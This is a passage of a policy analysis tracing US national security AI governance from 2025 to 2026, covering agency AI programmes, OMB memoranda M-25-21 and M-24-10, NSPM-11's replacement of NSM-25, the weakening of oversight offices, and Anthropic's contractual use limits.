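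Major General Robert Kinney holds the post at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces military intelligence. He is also an assistant to the agency's director, responsible for "accelerating digital modernization", according to War Room's *Robert Kinney* (2026). The DIA has a chatbot, ChatDIA, which Breaking Defense called the first of its kind on the intelligence community's top-secret network. In August the agency was partway through a 90-day effort to build its first agency-wide AI platform. It had also completed eight or nine fast-track purchasing agreements, some within days, ExecutiveGov reported.

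Kinney wants to build AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, within about a year. Later, an agent that manages intelligence collection might deal directly with others that plan strikes or supplies. In DefenseScoop's *DIA's artificial intelligence chief envisions 'agent-to-agents' interactions that support military operations* (2026), he said that for some missions a person could be "on the loop", supervising the agents, but that for missions with irreversible effects, such as strikes, a person should always be "in the loop". This principle is sensible, but he stated it on a panel and it is not a published rule. According to GovCIO Media, Kinney has also acknowledged that the DIA must do more to develop ways to test and continuously monitor agents.

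The DIA is connecting AI to its older datasets through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to data and tools. Feldman expected the interim guidance to favour this kind of adaptation, because the data stay in a database where staff can delete them. But this is also a common way to keep a model's answers current, so the DIA might have done the same without the guidance.

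At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, chief AI officer Michelle Aten said that staff were working on common standards for data and AI, so that the data would be ready when new tools arrived. A task force called ADROIT compares the agency's AI tools to see which are worth the money and which duplicate each other. The NGA is also designing agents for individual tasks, which it hopes to make available across the IC. Aten said that the agency needs to monitor the agents continuously, withdraw any that behave abnormally, and fix them before using them again. That should catch an agent whose behaviour suddenly changes, but it would be less likely to catch one that had misread the same kind of image from the start, because its mistakes would look normal.

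The FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told the conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses of AI, involving "all manner of risk". The public inventory it posted in January listed only 50, FedScoop noted. Nine of those were high-impact, MeriTalk reported, including biometric matching and vehicle tracking. The difference of 89 does not prove that the FBI broke the reporting rules, because the inventory was for 2025 and excludes AI in national security systems and in the IC. Some of the 89 may be new and others exempt, but Noyes's total does not show how many are in each group.

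An internal AI Review Board assesses the risks of each FBI use of AI. FBI Director Kash Patel presented the board as part of a reform, writing that AI had "almost zero role" at the bureau when he arrived, according to crypto.news. That is an exaggeration, since the FBI's 2024 inventory listed 19 uses. The bureau also had an AI Ethics Council, whose pending reviews averaged 170 days in 2024, Biometric Update reported. In June 2025 the council was still examining every deployment.

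It is unclear whether the board has replaced the council. The growth in approved uses suggests that reviews have become faster, possibly because the FBI has more reviewers, easier cases or lower standards. The number of proposals the board has rejected or sent back would help show which, but the FBI does not appear to have published it.

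## January 2025 to June 2026: the old rules under a new administration

President Trump inherited NSM-25, the 2024 Framework and ICD 505 when he took office on 20 January 2025. Over the next 16 months his administration rewrote the civilian rules on AI but left the national security rules formally in force. It also removed or weakened several offices that checked how agencies used AI.

### Two reviews of NSM-25

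Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, noted that Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day. Trump did not do so that day, but he signed Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. The order also required the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued and recommend which to rescind within 45 days, by 6 March 2025.

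On 14 March Trump signed a second list of rescissions, Executive Order 14236, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It revoked 18 more documents, including two national security memoranda (one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales). NSM-25 was not on this list either. The adviser may not have recommended rescinding it, or Trump may have wanted a replacement ready first.

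NSM-25 came under a separate review. On 23 January Trump had signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It ordered three of his advisers to examine everything officials had done under the revoked Executive Order 14110, including NSM-25. The advisers had to identify any action that conflicted with or hindered a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

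Trump's order required a review of Biden's AI measures, and agencies had to act only on what the reviewers found objectionable. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) overstates the order by describing it as telling officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models.

Where an agency could not change an objectionable rule immediately, officials had to provide "all available exemptions" until it could. This instruction could have weakened the 2024 Framework without anyone rescinding it. If the reviewers had called the Framework an obstacle, chief AI officers would have had a reason to grant waivers freely.

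The administration does not appear to have published any finding on NSM-25. In April 2025 Joshua Geltzer, former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said on Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* (2025) that national security policy was in "wait and see mode". The host, Brianna Rosen, said NSM-25 was still in place.

NSM-25 stayed in place for another 14 months. When Trump replaced it with NSPM-11, the White House objected to NSM-25's "ideological mandates" in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). He may have waited partly because Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise its memoranda but set no deadline for NSM-25. Much of NSM-25 also suited the new administration, including its measures on power for data centres and faster adoption of AI.

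### Whether agencies kept applying the 2024 Framework

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* still bound agencies until June 2026. It assigned all other federal AI to the civilian rules in M-24-10 "and its successor policies", so the division between the two sets of rules remained when OMB replaced M-24-10.

There is little evidence that agencies followed the Framework. The CIA's privacy office reported working to align with it during 2025, and ODNI kept the references to NSM-25 when it amended ICD 505 that year. Trump's decision to rescind NSM-25's "associated guidance" in 2026 also suggests that the White House thought the guidance still had some force. These facts show that officials treated the Framework as current, but not how many systems agencies tested or whether anyone stopped using a system that failed.

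The national security adviser, who was supposed to receive the agencies' inventories and waiver reports, also changed. Mike Waltz left the post in May 2025, and Marco Rubio took it on while remaining Secretary of State. Agencies that sent their reports late, or not at all, may have had less reason to expect the White House to follow up.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

OMB issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Executive Order 14179. It replaced M-24-10, which Shalanda Young, Biden's OMB director, had signed a year earlier. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

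The basic structure barely changed. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer and apply minimum practices to risky uses. M-24-10 had divided those uses into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with extra practices for the first group. OMB merged them into a single category of "high-impact" AI, the term the 2024 Framework had already used. A chief AI officer can still waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. As before, the officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where law and policy allow.

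The practices themselves became looser than those in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024).

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Deciding that a listed use is not risky after all | The chief AI officer decides, after a risk assessment, and tells OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate" official decides and notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB sees the decision on request |
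| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups, look for proxies for traits such as race, and stop using the AI for decisions if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains too high | Describe any data on protected groups, and any planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required, subject to other law | No separate requirement |
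| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Human review of a system in use | At least once a year, with new tests | Periodic, "where feasible" |
| Public involvement | Consult the communities affected | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Pilots | Covered, apart from controlled testing | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

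Dropping the notice requirement weakens another safeguard that OMB kept. Agencies must still give people a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Suppose software wrongly marks a woman's benefit claim as fraudulent and the agency refuses it. Under M-24-10, the agency would normally have had to tell her that AI had contributed to the refusal. Under M-25-21, she may be able to appeal, but if nobody tells her about the software, she may spend the appeal arguing about her paperwork instead of the model's error.

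OMB also changed the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, which now covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. But this is also the main test for whether a use is high-impact, so an agency that denies the AI was a principal basis can argue that the presumption never applied. The 2024 Framework avoided this problem by presuming that a listed use was high-impact if AI significantly influenced the outcome.

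M-24-10 told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. M-25-21 has no equivalent sentence, though agencies must stop using a high-impact system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. The new memorandum is clearer about responsibility in one respect, because a named person must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use after receiving comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it. This makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

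Geltzer called it a "caricature" to say that the guardrails were gone. The Federation of American Scientists also found much in common between the two memoranda but described the new one as more flexible and agency-driven. That description is fair, but the flexibility matters most to agencies that are behind schedule. The new deadline gave agencies 16 more months to adopt practices that had already been due, so the FBI's unfinished work in January 2026 did not necessarily break the rules.

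### How M-25-21 treats intelligence and defence

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. It also exempts elements of the IC from the sections on identifying high-impact uses and applying the minimum practices, even when their AI runs on other systems. M-24-10 had made the same exemption, though OMB encouraged the elements to follow the practices anyway.

The two exemptions left a small gap. If an intelligence agency used AI to schedule repairs to its car park on an ordinary office network, the AI would probably not have been part of a national security system, so the 2024 Framework would not have covered it. OMB's minimum practices would not have applied either, and ICD 505 would have been the main AI policy for it. Scheduling repairs is unlikely to do much harm, but an unclassified hiring tool could have fallen into the same gap.

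The Department of Defense must follow the minimum practices in OMB's memoranda, as other departments do, except in its national security systems and intelligence elements. The practices would apply, for example, to software that recommends treatment at a military hospital. Rosen said on the podcast that the memoranda did not apply to the department or the intelligence community, but the department's exemption is narrower than that.

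The public can see less of the department's AI than of most other departments', because OMB does not require the department to list its uses individually. M-24-10 instead required it to publish yearly totals, including how many uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the practices. M-25-21 did not repeat that requirement. OMB could still ask for the figures in its separate reporting instructions, but their publication is no longer guaranteed.

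### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January 2026. The strategy was meant to speed up the use of AI across the Pentagon, ExecutiveGov reported. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not behave entirely as its makers intend.

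The Secretary listed testing and certification among the processes that could block rapid deployment, and created a board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. Although the safeguards in the 2024 Framework were not statutory, the board could not lawfully waive them, because they came from the President and a Secretary cannot give a board the power to set aside the President's instructions. Only chief AI officers could waive them. It is not publicly known whether the board ever did so anyway.

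Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. Under such a term, a supplier cannot forbid a military use that the law allows. The government's own limits remained and became more important, because suppliers could no longer add their own. The demand for these terms was central to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

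In May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks. Those networks are national security systems, so the 2024 Framework covered any high-impact use of the new tools until Trump rescinded it weeks later.

### ODNI's plan for an AI policy framework

On 26 March 2026 ODNI announced that it was developing "the policy framework, governance, and standards" needed to speed up AI adoption. The statement was the last of eight items in *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026). The work covered AI "for cybersecurity and other critical technology", which could mean a narrow policy on defending networks or a broad one on AI in general. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) cited an unnamed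 official as saying that ODNI was also trying to align its systems and policies with the Defense Department's.

ODNI already had a policy framework for AI in ICD 505, and Congress had told the intelligence community three months earlier to set standards for testing models. The announcement mentioned neither, so outsiders could not tell whether the new framework would replace the directive, add to it or carry out Congress's instructions. Trump issued NSPM-11 ten weeks after the announcement, and ODNI does not appear to have published the framework since.

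The same release described two finished projects that affect how quickly agencies can adopt software. ODNI set up a shared record of cybersecurity approvals and issued policies to help intelligence and defence agencies accept each other's approvals, which should save a lot of duplicated work. However, a security approval mainly concerns whether software is safe to connect to a network, so a translation model could be approved and still translate badly.

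### The condition of the oversight offices

The Department of Homeland Security cut most of the civil liberties staff on whom the 2024 Framework relied. On 21 March 2025 it announced cuts that would close its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and two immigration ombudsman's offices. A department spokesperson said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. Advocacy groups sued in April, in *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. Department of Homeland Security*, arguing that only Congress could abolish offices it had created. The department then told the court that it would still carry out its legal duties. It could do so with far fewer people, but a small office that must also handle complaints about detention and border searches has little time to examine an AI system.

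Congress also created the post of civil liberties officer at ODNI. On 20 August 2025, Director Tulsi Gabbard announced that ODNI would cut its staff by more than 40%. It is not publicly clear how many of those cuts were in the civil liberties office.

Trump removed about 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, including those at the Defense and State Departments. The Defense Department's office was one of the two that in 2021 began examining the NSA's use of AI. In *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that the removals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. But she did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, since Trump could have given the notice and removed them again.

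The offices of the removed inspectors general continued to work under other leaders. Almost a year after the removals, the State Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), issued in January, opened with a message from a "Senior Official Performing the Duties of the Inspector General". A temporary head can run audits but may hesitate to start one that would anger the officials who choose the permanent head.

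The Intelligence Community Inspector General, who has a separate office, also continued to report. The office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) covers October 2025 to March 2026 and has sections on hotline complaints and new recommendations. It is about half as long as the *Semiannual Report* (2025) for the same months a year earlier, but length is a poor measure of how closely an office is watching AI.

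The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was weakened most, because the removals of January 2025 left it with only one member. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that Trump had removed them unlawfully. An appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July while it considered the case. Without a quorum, the board could not formally open an investigation into whether agencies had begun the AI safeguards that were due in April 2025.

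## The June 2026 memorandum and what it replaced

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it as the main presidential policy on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) consists of general principles, a few broad prohibitions and a long list of tasks. Trump left the detailed rules to his officials, who had 90 or 120 days to write most of them. Six months later the public had seen neither the new rules for AI in national security systems nor the new policy on autonomous weapons.

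### The four pillars

The policy has four "pillars":

- Adoption. Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay.
- Adaptation. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
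- Assurance. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. No company or adversary may have the ability to disable a system that missions depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval.
- Accountability. Agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

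The memorandum defines the four qualities in the assurance pillar. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust system keeps doing so when conditions change, even if its makers did not intend it for the new conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor the system and correct it. A speech-to-text tool that works well on one region's dialect but badly on another's would be reliable in the first region but not robust.

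None of the four definitions covers fairness, so a model that flags travellers could meet them all and still wrongly flag members of one ethnic group six times as often as everyone else. Under the 2024 Framework, agencies had to look for such disparities in high-impact systems.

Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted that the pillars would become contract requirements for AI suppliers. NSPM-11 already orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

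### The case against NSM-25

Trump wrote that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", allowed dangerous dependence on single vendors and made it hard for the military to adopt the best technology. In its fact sheet, the White House also accused them of "ideological mandates".

The last charge has some basis. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* gave chief AI officers 18 duties, two of which were to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance and to favour uses of AI that would advance "equitable outcomes". But Trump could have deleted those lines and kept the rules on testing and human oversight.

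The other charges are harder to assess. The White House did not identify any part of NSM-25 that made agencies depend on one supplier, or name a project that the safeguards had delayed. The safeguards probably took up staff time. The agencies published almost nothing about the results, so it is unknown whether the safeguards prevented enough mistakes to justify that time.

### Censorship, ideological bias and surveillance

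Under the accountability pillar, national security agencies may not develop or use "American AI technologies" to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. These prohibitions took effect immediately. Agency officials cannot waive them, because NSPM-11 allows waivers only for contracts with suppliers, but the prohibitions are worded so generally that officials would rarely need to.

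NSPM-11's rule on speech could be broader than the 2024 rule, which prohibited only unlawful burdens on speech. For example, the 2024 rule let an agency use AI to find classified passages in a former officer's manuscript. Under NSPM-11, the officer could call this censorship. The agency would reply that publishing secrets is not free speech in the relevant sense, and it would almost certainly act on that view.

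NSPM-11 does not define "ideological bias". The White House fact sheet mentions an executive order of July 2025 against AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", so the main concern is probably political slant in chatbots. The phrase might still discourage ordinary checks for bias. Retraining the traveller model to reduce its false alarms about one ethnic group would correct errors, but a manager might worry that it would look ideological. Managers in the Intelligence Community (IC) have some protection, because ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes reducing unintended bias as critical to adopting AI faster.

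In the rule on surveillance, "unauthorized" covers slightly more than "unlawful" because it includes legal surveillance that nobody with the authority has approved. Neither word restricts surveillance that is both lawful and approved. If government lawyers conclude that an agency may buy Americans' location records from a data broker, the rule does not stop the agency from using AI to work out where each person sleeps and worships.

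The memorandum also requires all use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution, and laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens". The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected to that phrase in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) because privacy law also protects U.S. persons who are not citizens. A presidential memorandum cannot take away rights under a statute or the Constitution, and the Attorney General's procedures still cover permanent residents. But officials may take the phrase literally and design new AI safeguards only for citizens.

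The phrase "American AI technologies" causes a similar problem because, read literally, it excludes foreign open-source models that agencies have adapted. The omission is probably careless drafting, and the sentence on the Constitution and privacy law still applies to any AI.

### The nine prohibitions after June 2026

The table compares the 2024 prohibitions with NSPM-11 and with other rules that remain in force.

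| Prohibited in 2024 | Counterpart in NSPM-11 | Other law or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people based solely on their exercise of legal rights | Partial: the ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance | The First Amendment; limits in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Partial: the ban on censorship, with nothing specific on lawyers | The Constitution |
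| Unlawfully disadvantaging people because of race, religion, sex and similar traits | None | The Constitution and civil rights laws; ICD 505, in the IC |
| Inferring emotions without a lawful and justified reason | None | No general ban |
| Inferring religion, race, sexual orientation and similar traits from biometric data alone | None | No general ban |
| Estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Partial: a general duty to test AI | The law of war and military policy, which require care to spare civilians |
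| Making the final decision on immigration status or entry | None | Immigration statutes, which assign many of these decisions to officers and judges |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI without a sufficient warning | None | ICD 505, which requires notice of AI's role, with exceptions for security |
| Removing the human from critical steps in nuclear decisions | None | A policy that Congress adopted in December 2024 in favour of human action in carrying out the President's decisions |

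The new rules on tracking and speech mostly restate existing law, as the 2024 versions did. The two 2024 rules that have no counterpart, on emotions and biometric data, were among those that went furthest beyond existing law. Agencies are no longer under a presidential ban on using software to guess travellers' religion from their faces. An agency that then detained people for their religion would break the law, but a traveller would have to prove that the guess had caused the detention.

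NSPM-11 dropped the most useful details of the 2024 rule on casualty estimates. Agencies must still test AI, but they no longer have to test it for each well-defined use or have someone trained in making casualty estimates oversee them. A commander who used a model tested only on farmhouses to estimate casualties in city apartment blocks would have breached the 2024 rule. Under NSPM-11, the commander could argue that the agency had tested the model rigorously, although the model's weakness in a new setting would be evidence that it was not robust.

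### What the rescission reached

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" in a single sentence that neither lists the guidance nor sets a transition period. That guidance clearly includes the 2024 Framework, because Biden's officials wrote it to carry out section 4.2 of NSM-25. It probably also includes anything departments issued to apply the Framework. Rescinding the Framework ended its inventories of high-impact uses, its annual counts of waivers and its instruction to update whistleblower protections for people who report harmful AI.

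The 2020 ethics principles remain in effect. They predate NSM-25 by more than four years, and according to PolicyRisk's summary of the relevant statute, the DNI's AI policies must still follow them. The status of the interim guidance on foundation models is less certain because ODNI released it a month after NSM-25. However, the older rules it interprets remain in force, so this uncertainty matters less.

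ICD 505 is the directive whose status is hardest to determine. It cites as its authority the National Security Act of 1947, the 2022 statute on the DNI's AI policies, and Executive Order 12333. Trump changed none of these, and ODNI's list of directives still included ICD 505 on 15 July, 40 days after the rescission. One could argue that the directive is "associated guidance", since its text says it advances the goals of NSM-25. But NSPM-11 orders agencies to update their existing policies to match the memorandum, which suggests that those policies stay in force until someone changes them.

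Most of ICD 505 can operate without NSM-25, including the rules on audits, training data and the registry of models, and the requirements that staff remain accountable for analysis based on AI and be able to reject its recommendations when appropriate. The rules on risk, however, depend on NSM-25. ODNI required the IC's chief AI officer to create a risk management framework containing at least the use restrictions and minimum practices "established in" NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework, and impact assessments must be consistent with both documents. ODNI allowed for "successor documents" to the 2020 ethics guidance but not to NSM-25, so NSPM-11 does not automatically take NSM-25's place in these rules.

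There are two ways to read these references. On the first, the DNI adopted the contents of the 2024 documents as rules for the IC. A DNI can require agencies to follow a text that no longer binds anyone else, just as a contract can refer to a technical standard that its publisher has since withdrawn. On this reading, the NSA still may not infer a person's religion from a photograph alone, but an Army police unit outside the IC may. On the second, ODNI meant to apply presidential policy only while it was in force, so the references have had no effect since 5 June.

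The first reading fits the words better, because the 2024 text is easy to identify and nothing in NSPM-11 expressly forbids the DNI from keeping stricter rules than the President's. The second reading is probably closer to what the White House wanted, given its complaints about bureaucracy, and a lawyer who wanted to approve a project could defend it. A short amendment to ICD 505 would settle the question, but ODNI does not appear to have published one. It is also unclear whether the chief AI officer ever finished the risk management framework. If not, the first reading may preserve only an instruction to write rules.

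In November 2026 the IC's public website still listed the 2020 principles and the 2024 Framework, with "SI" in place of "AI" in both titles. Someone had therefore updated the Framework's title after Trump's order of 29 September on "Super Intelligence", which came almost four months after he rescinded the Framework. The listing does not put the Framework back into force. ODNI may have kept the link because ICD 505 still refers to the document, but a simple search-and-replace is at least as likely.

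### National security systems between two sets of rules

While the 2024 Framework was in force, either it or OMB's civilian rules covered every federal use of AI. The rescission ended that guarantee, and M-25-21 still does not cover AI in national security systems. From 5 June 2026, therefore, no detailed government-wide rule required agencies to assess the impact of such AI, have it independently evaluated or check it for bias, at least until officials issued the replacement policy that NSPM-11 ordered.

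Some rules still covered these systems. NSPM-11's general duties to test AI and respect civil liberties applied immediately. ICD 505 covered the IC, the military had its own directives, and surveillance law had not changed. The gap was widest for civilian departments that run national security systems with no IC element involved.

Suppose the Department of Commerce uses AI on a classified network to rank its employees by insider-threat risk. Until 5 June, this use was presumed to be high-impact, so the department had to follow the minimum practices and, if the ranking contributed to an adverse employment decision, normally tell the employee. After that date, it still had to test the model "rigorously", but no government-wide AI policy specified what the test had to show, who had to review it or whether the department had to tell the employee.

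Trump could have avoided the gap by keeping the old safeguards until the new ones were ready. He did this for autonomous weapons, ordering an update to Defense Directive 3000.09 without rescinding it.

### The deadlines of 3 September and 3 October

NSPM-11 set four tasks due within 90 days and seven due within 120. The table shows those most relevant to safeguards, along with the 90-day plan for computing.

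| Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Publicly known by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September | No revision |
| Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, modelled on M-25-21 where appropriate | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September | No published version |
| Issue a classified annex to NSPM-11 | No official named | 3 September | Nothing, and its contents would be secret |
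| Plan access to advanced computing, including a range for testing AI | The President's science adviser and OMB | 3 September | No published plan |
| Develop a joint strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | DNI, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October | No published strategy |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and DNI | 3 October | No published methods |

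The other five 120-day tasks were to speed up purchasing, help companies protect their models, let agencies exchange data and models, train staff, and start building a reserve of outside AI experts.

The governance policy matters most for the gap in the rules. The committee responsible for it normally sets security requirements for national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established that committee only a week after Trump assigned it the policy. Its members act through technology and security officials from the War Department, the IC, OMB and the NSA. No privacy officer is a member or listed adviser, although the committee can add advisers. The committee also had to rewrite its procedures within 30 days and review all its existing policies within 90, so a late AI policy would not be surprising.

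New guidance that closely copied M-25-21 would still not restore the nine prohibitions, because the civilian memorandum contains safeguards for high-impact uses but no list of banned ones. Agencies have to update their own policies to match "following the issuance" of the new guidance, so a delay would hold up those changes too, and the IC may not yet have had to revise ICD 505.

### Not issued, or not public

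Officials may have met a deadline even if no document has been published. The agencies had until October to send the testing methods to two White House officials, who would review them before any publication. The committee can likewise distribute its policies on classified networks to the operators of national security systems, and NSPM-11 required it to "issue" the AI policy, not to publish it.

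NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg News, revealed in June that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine two months earlier. The new version is unclassified, but the Pentagon had not released it, and the only public edition dated from 2018. The new version describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas at present a human starts it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

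If the Department of Defense changes its weapons directive, the new version is more likely to become public. The department cleared the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), for public release, and companies that design weapons need to know what the directive requires. It calls for systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten its definitions.

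Meanwhile, the department has continued work on autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a 30 November memo set deadlines for creating it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, listed milestones on careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but did not mention a new version of Directive 3000.09. This is weak evidence that the department has not issued one, in which case the 2023 version still applies.

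In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how a directive rewritten in 90 days would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He warned in his letter that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that the new annual review requirement puts the directive on a fixed cycle for the first time since 2012. That would make a rushed revision easier to correct, provided someone reports what went wrong.

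Changes meant to speed up adoption have been easier to see. The NSA planned a new centre for AI and the CIA opened an office to deal with companies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). The agencies may have planned some of these changes before June, and they have more reason to tell suppliers about a new office than about a new testing rule.

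### Whether law and command responsibility are enough

The administration argues for shorter rules on the grounds that the law already protects civil liberties and commanders are already accountable for what their forces do. The White House called constitutional protections "non-negotiable" and described a chain of command that runs from the American people through the President to the warfighter. On this view, officers are as responsible for relying on a bad AI model as for relying on a bad map, and a separate list of AI prohibitions mainly adds paperwork.

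Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, supports part of this argument. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations' pair of assessments by him and Nguyen, he found more continuity than change and said that keeping humans accountable was the right approach. The 2024 Framework also required military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". But he argued that accountability works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks, and that this White House had shown little sign of accepting limits on its power.

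Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead described the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The two judgements are compatible because both presidents wanted faster adoption and human responsibility, but Biden's officials also specified what the person responsible had to do before using a risky system.

EPIC focused on this difference. Four days after the signing, it wrote that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them and no substitute for the 2024 Framework. That was accurate at the time, but EPIC did not discuss the governance policy due in September, which could have addressed part of the complaint. Officials have not published that policy, so EPIC's criticism still applies to everything the public can read.

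Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association saw the memorandum as a move towards caution, citing its testing requirement and its limits on surveillance. Klare was comparing it with Trump's earlier AI policies, which emphasised removing barriers, and that comparison is fair. But the memorandum is less cautious than NSM-25, which also required testing and whose companion document specified much more about how to do it. Klare also described the ban on unlawful surveillance as covering US citizens, but the ban is not limited to them. Giovanni Rocco reacted more favourably in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

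The argument from command responsibility has a practical weakness, because a commander can fairly answer for a system only if someone has tested and monitored it to learn how often it fails and in what conditions. In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

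Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a nonbinding 2021 memo, so the findings are also evidence against relying on nonbinding guidance like ODNI's from 2020. The findings do not show that the stricter 2024 rules worked better, but they suggest that the department cannot assume commanders will receive the information for which NSPM-11 makes them answerable.

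The law also has gaps, as the table of prohibitions shows. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, viewed the memorandum more favourably than EPIC did and praised it for requiring both speed and safeguards. But he thought it left open whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful surveillance. He wanted Congress to write the ban on "unlawful" surveillance into statute and to fund independent evaluation of AI. Repeating the ban in statute would change little, however, unless Congress also decided which uses of AI to make unlawful, such as analysing purchased location data about Americans without a warrant.

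## Limits set by AI suppliers and by Congress

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in one sentence, but he cannot repeal a statute or rewrite a company's signed contract that way. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models, and the Department of War barred those models from its work. Congress has enacted few limits, though a defence bill now under negotiation could add some.

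### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the undisputed history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

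The two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy and could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so it would have had to learn of any violation from someone else.

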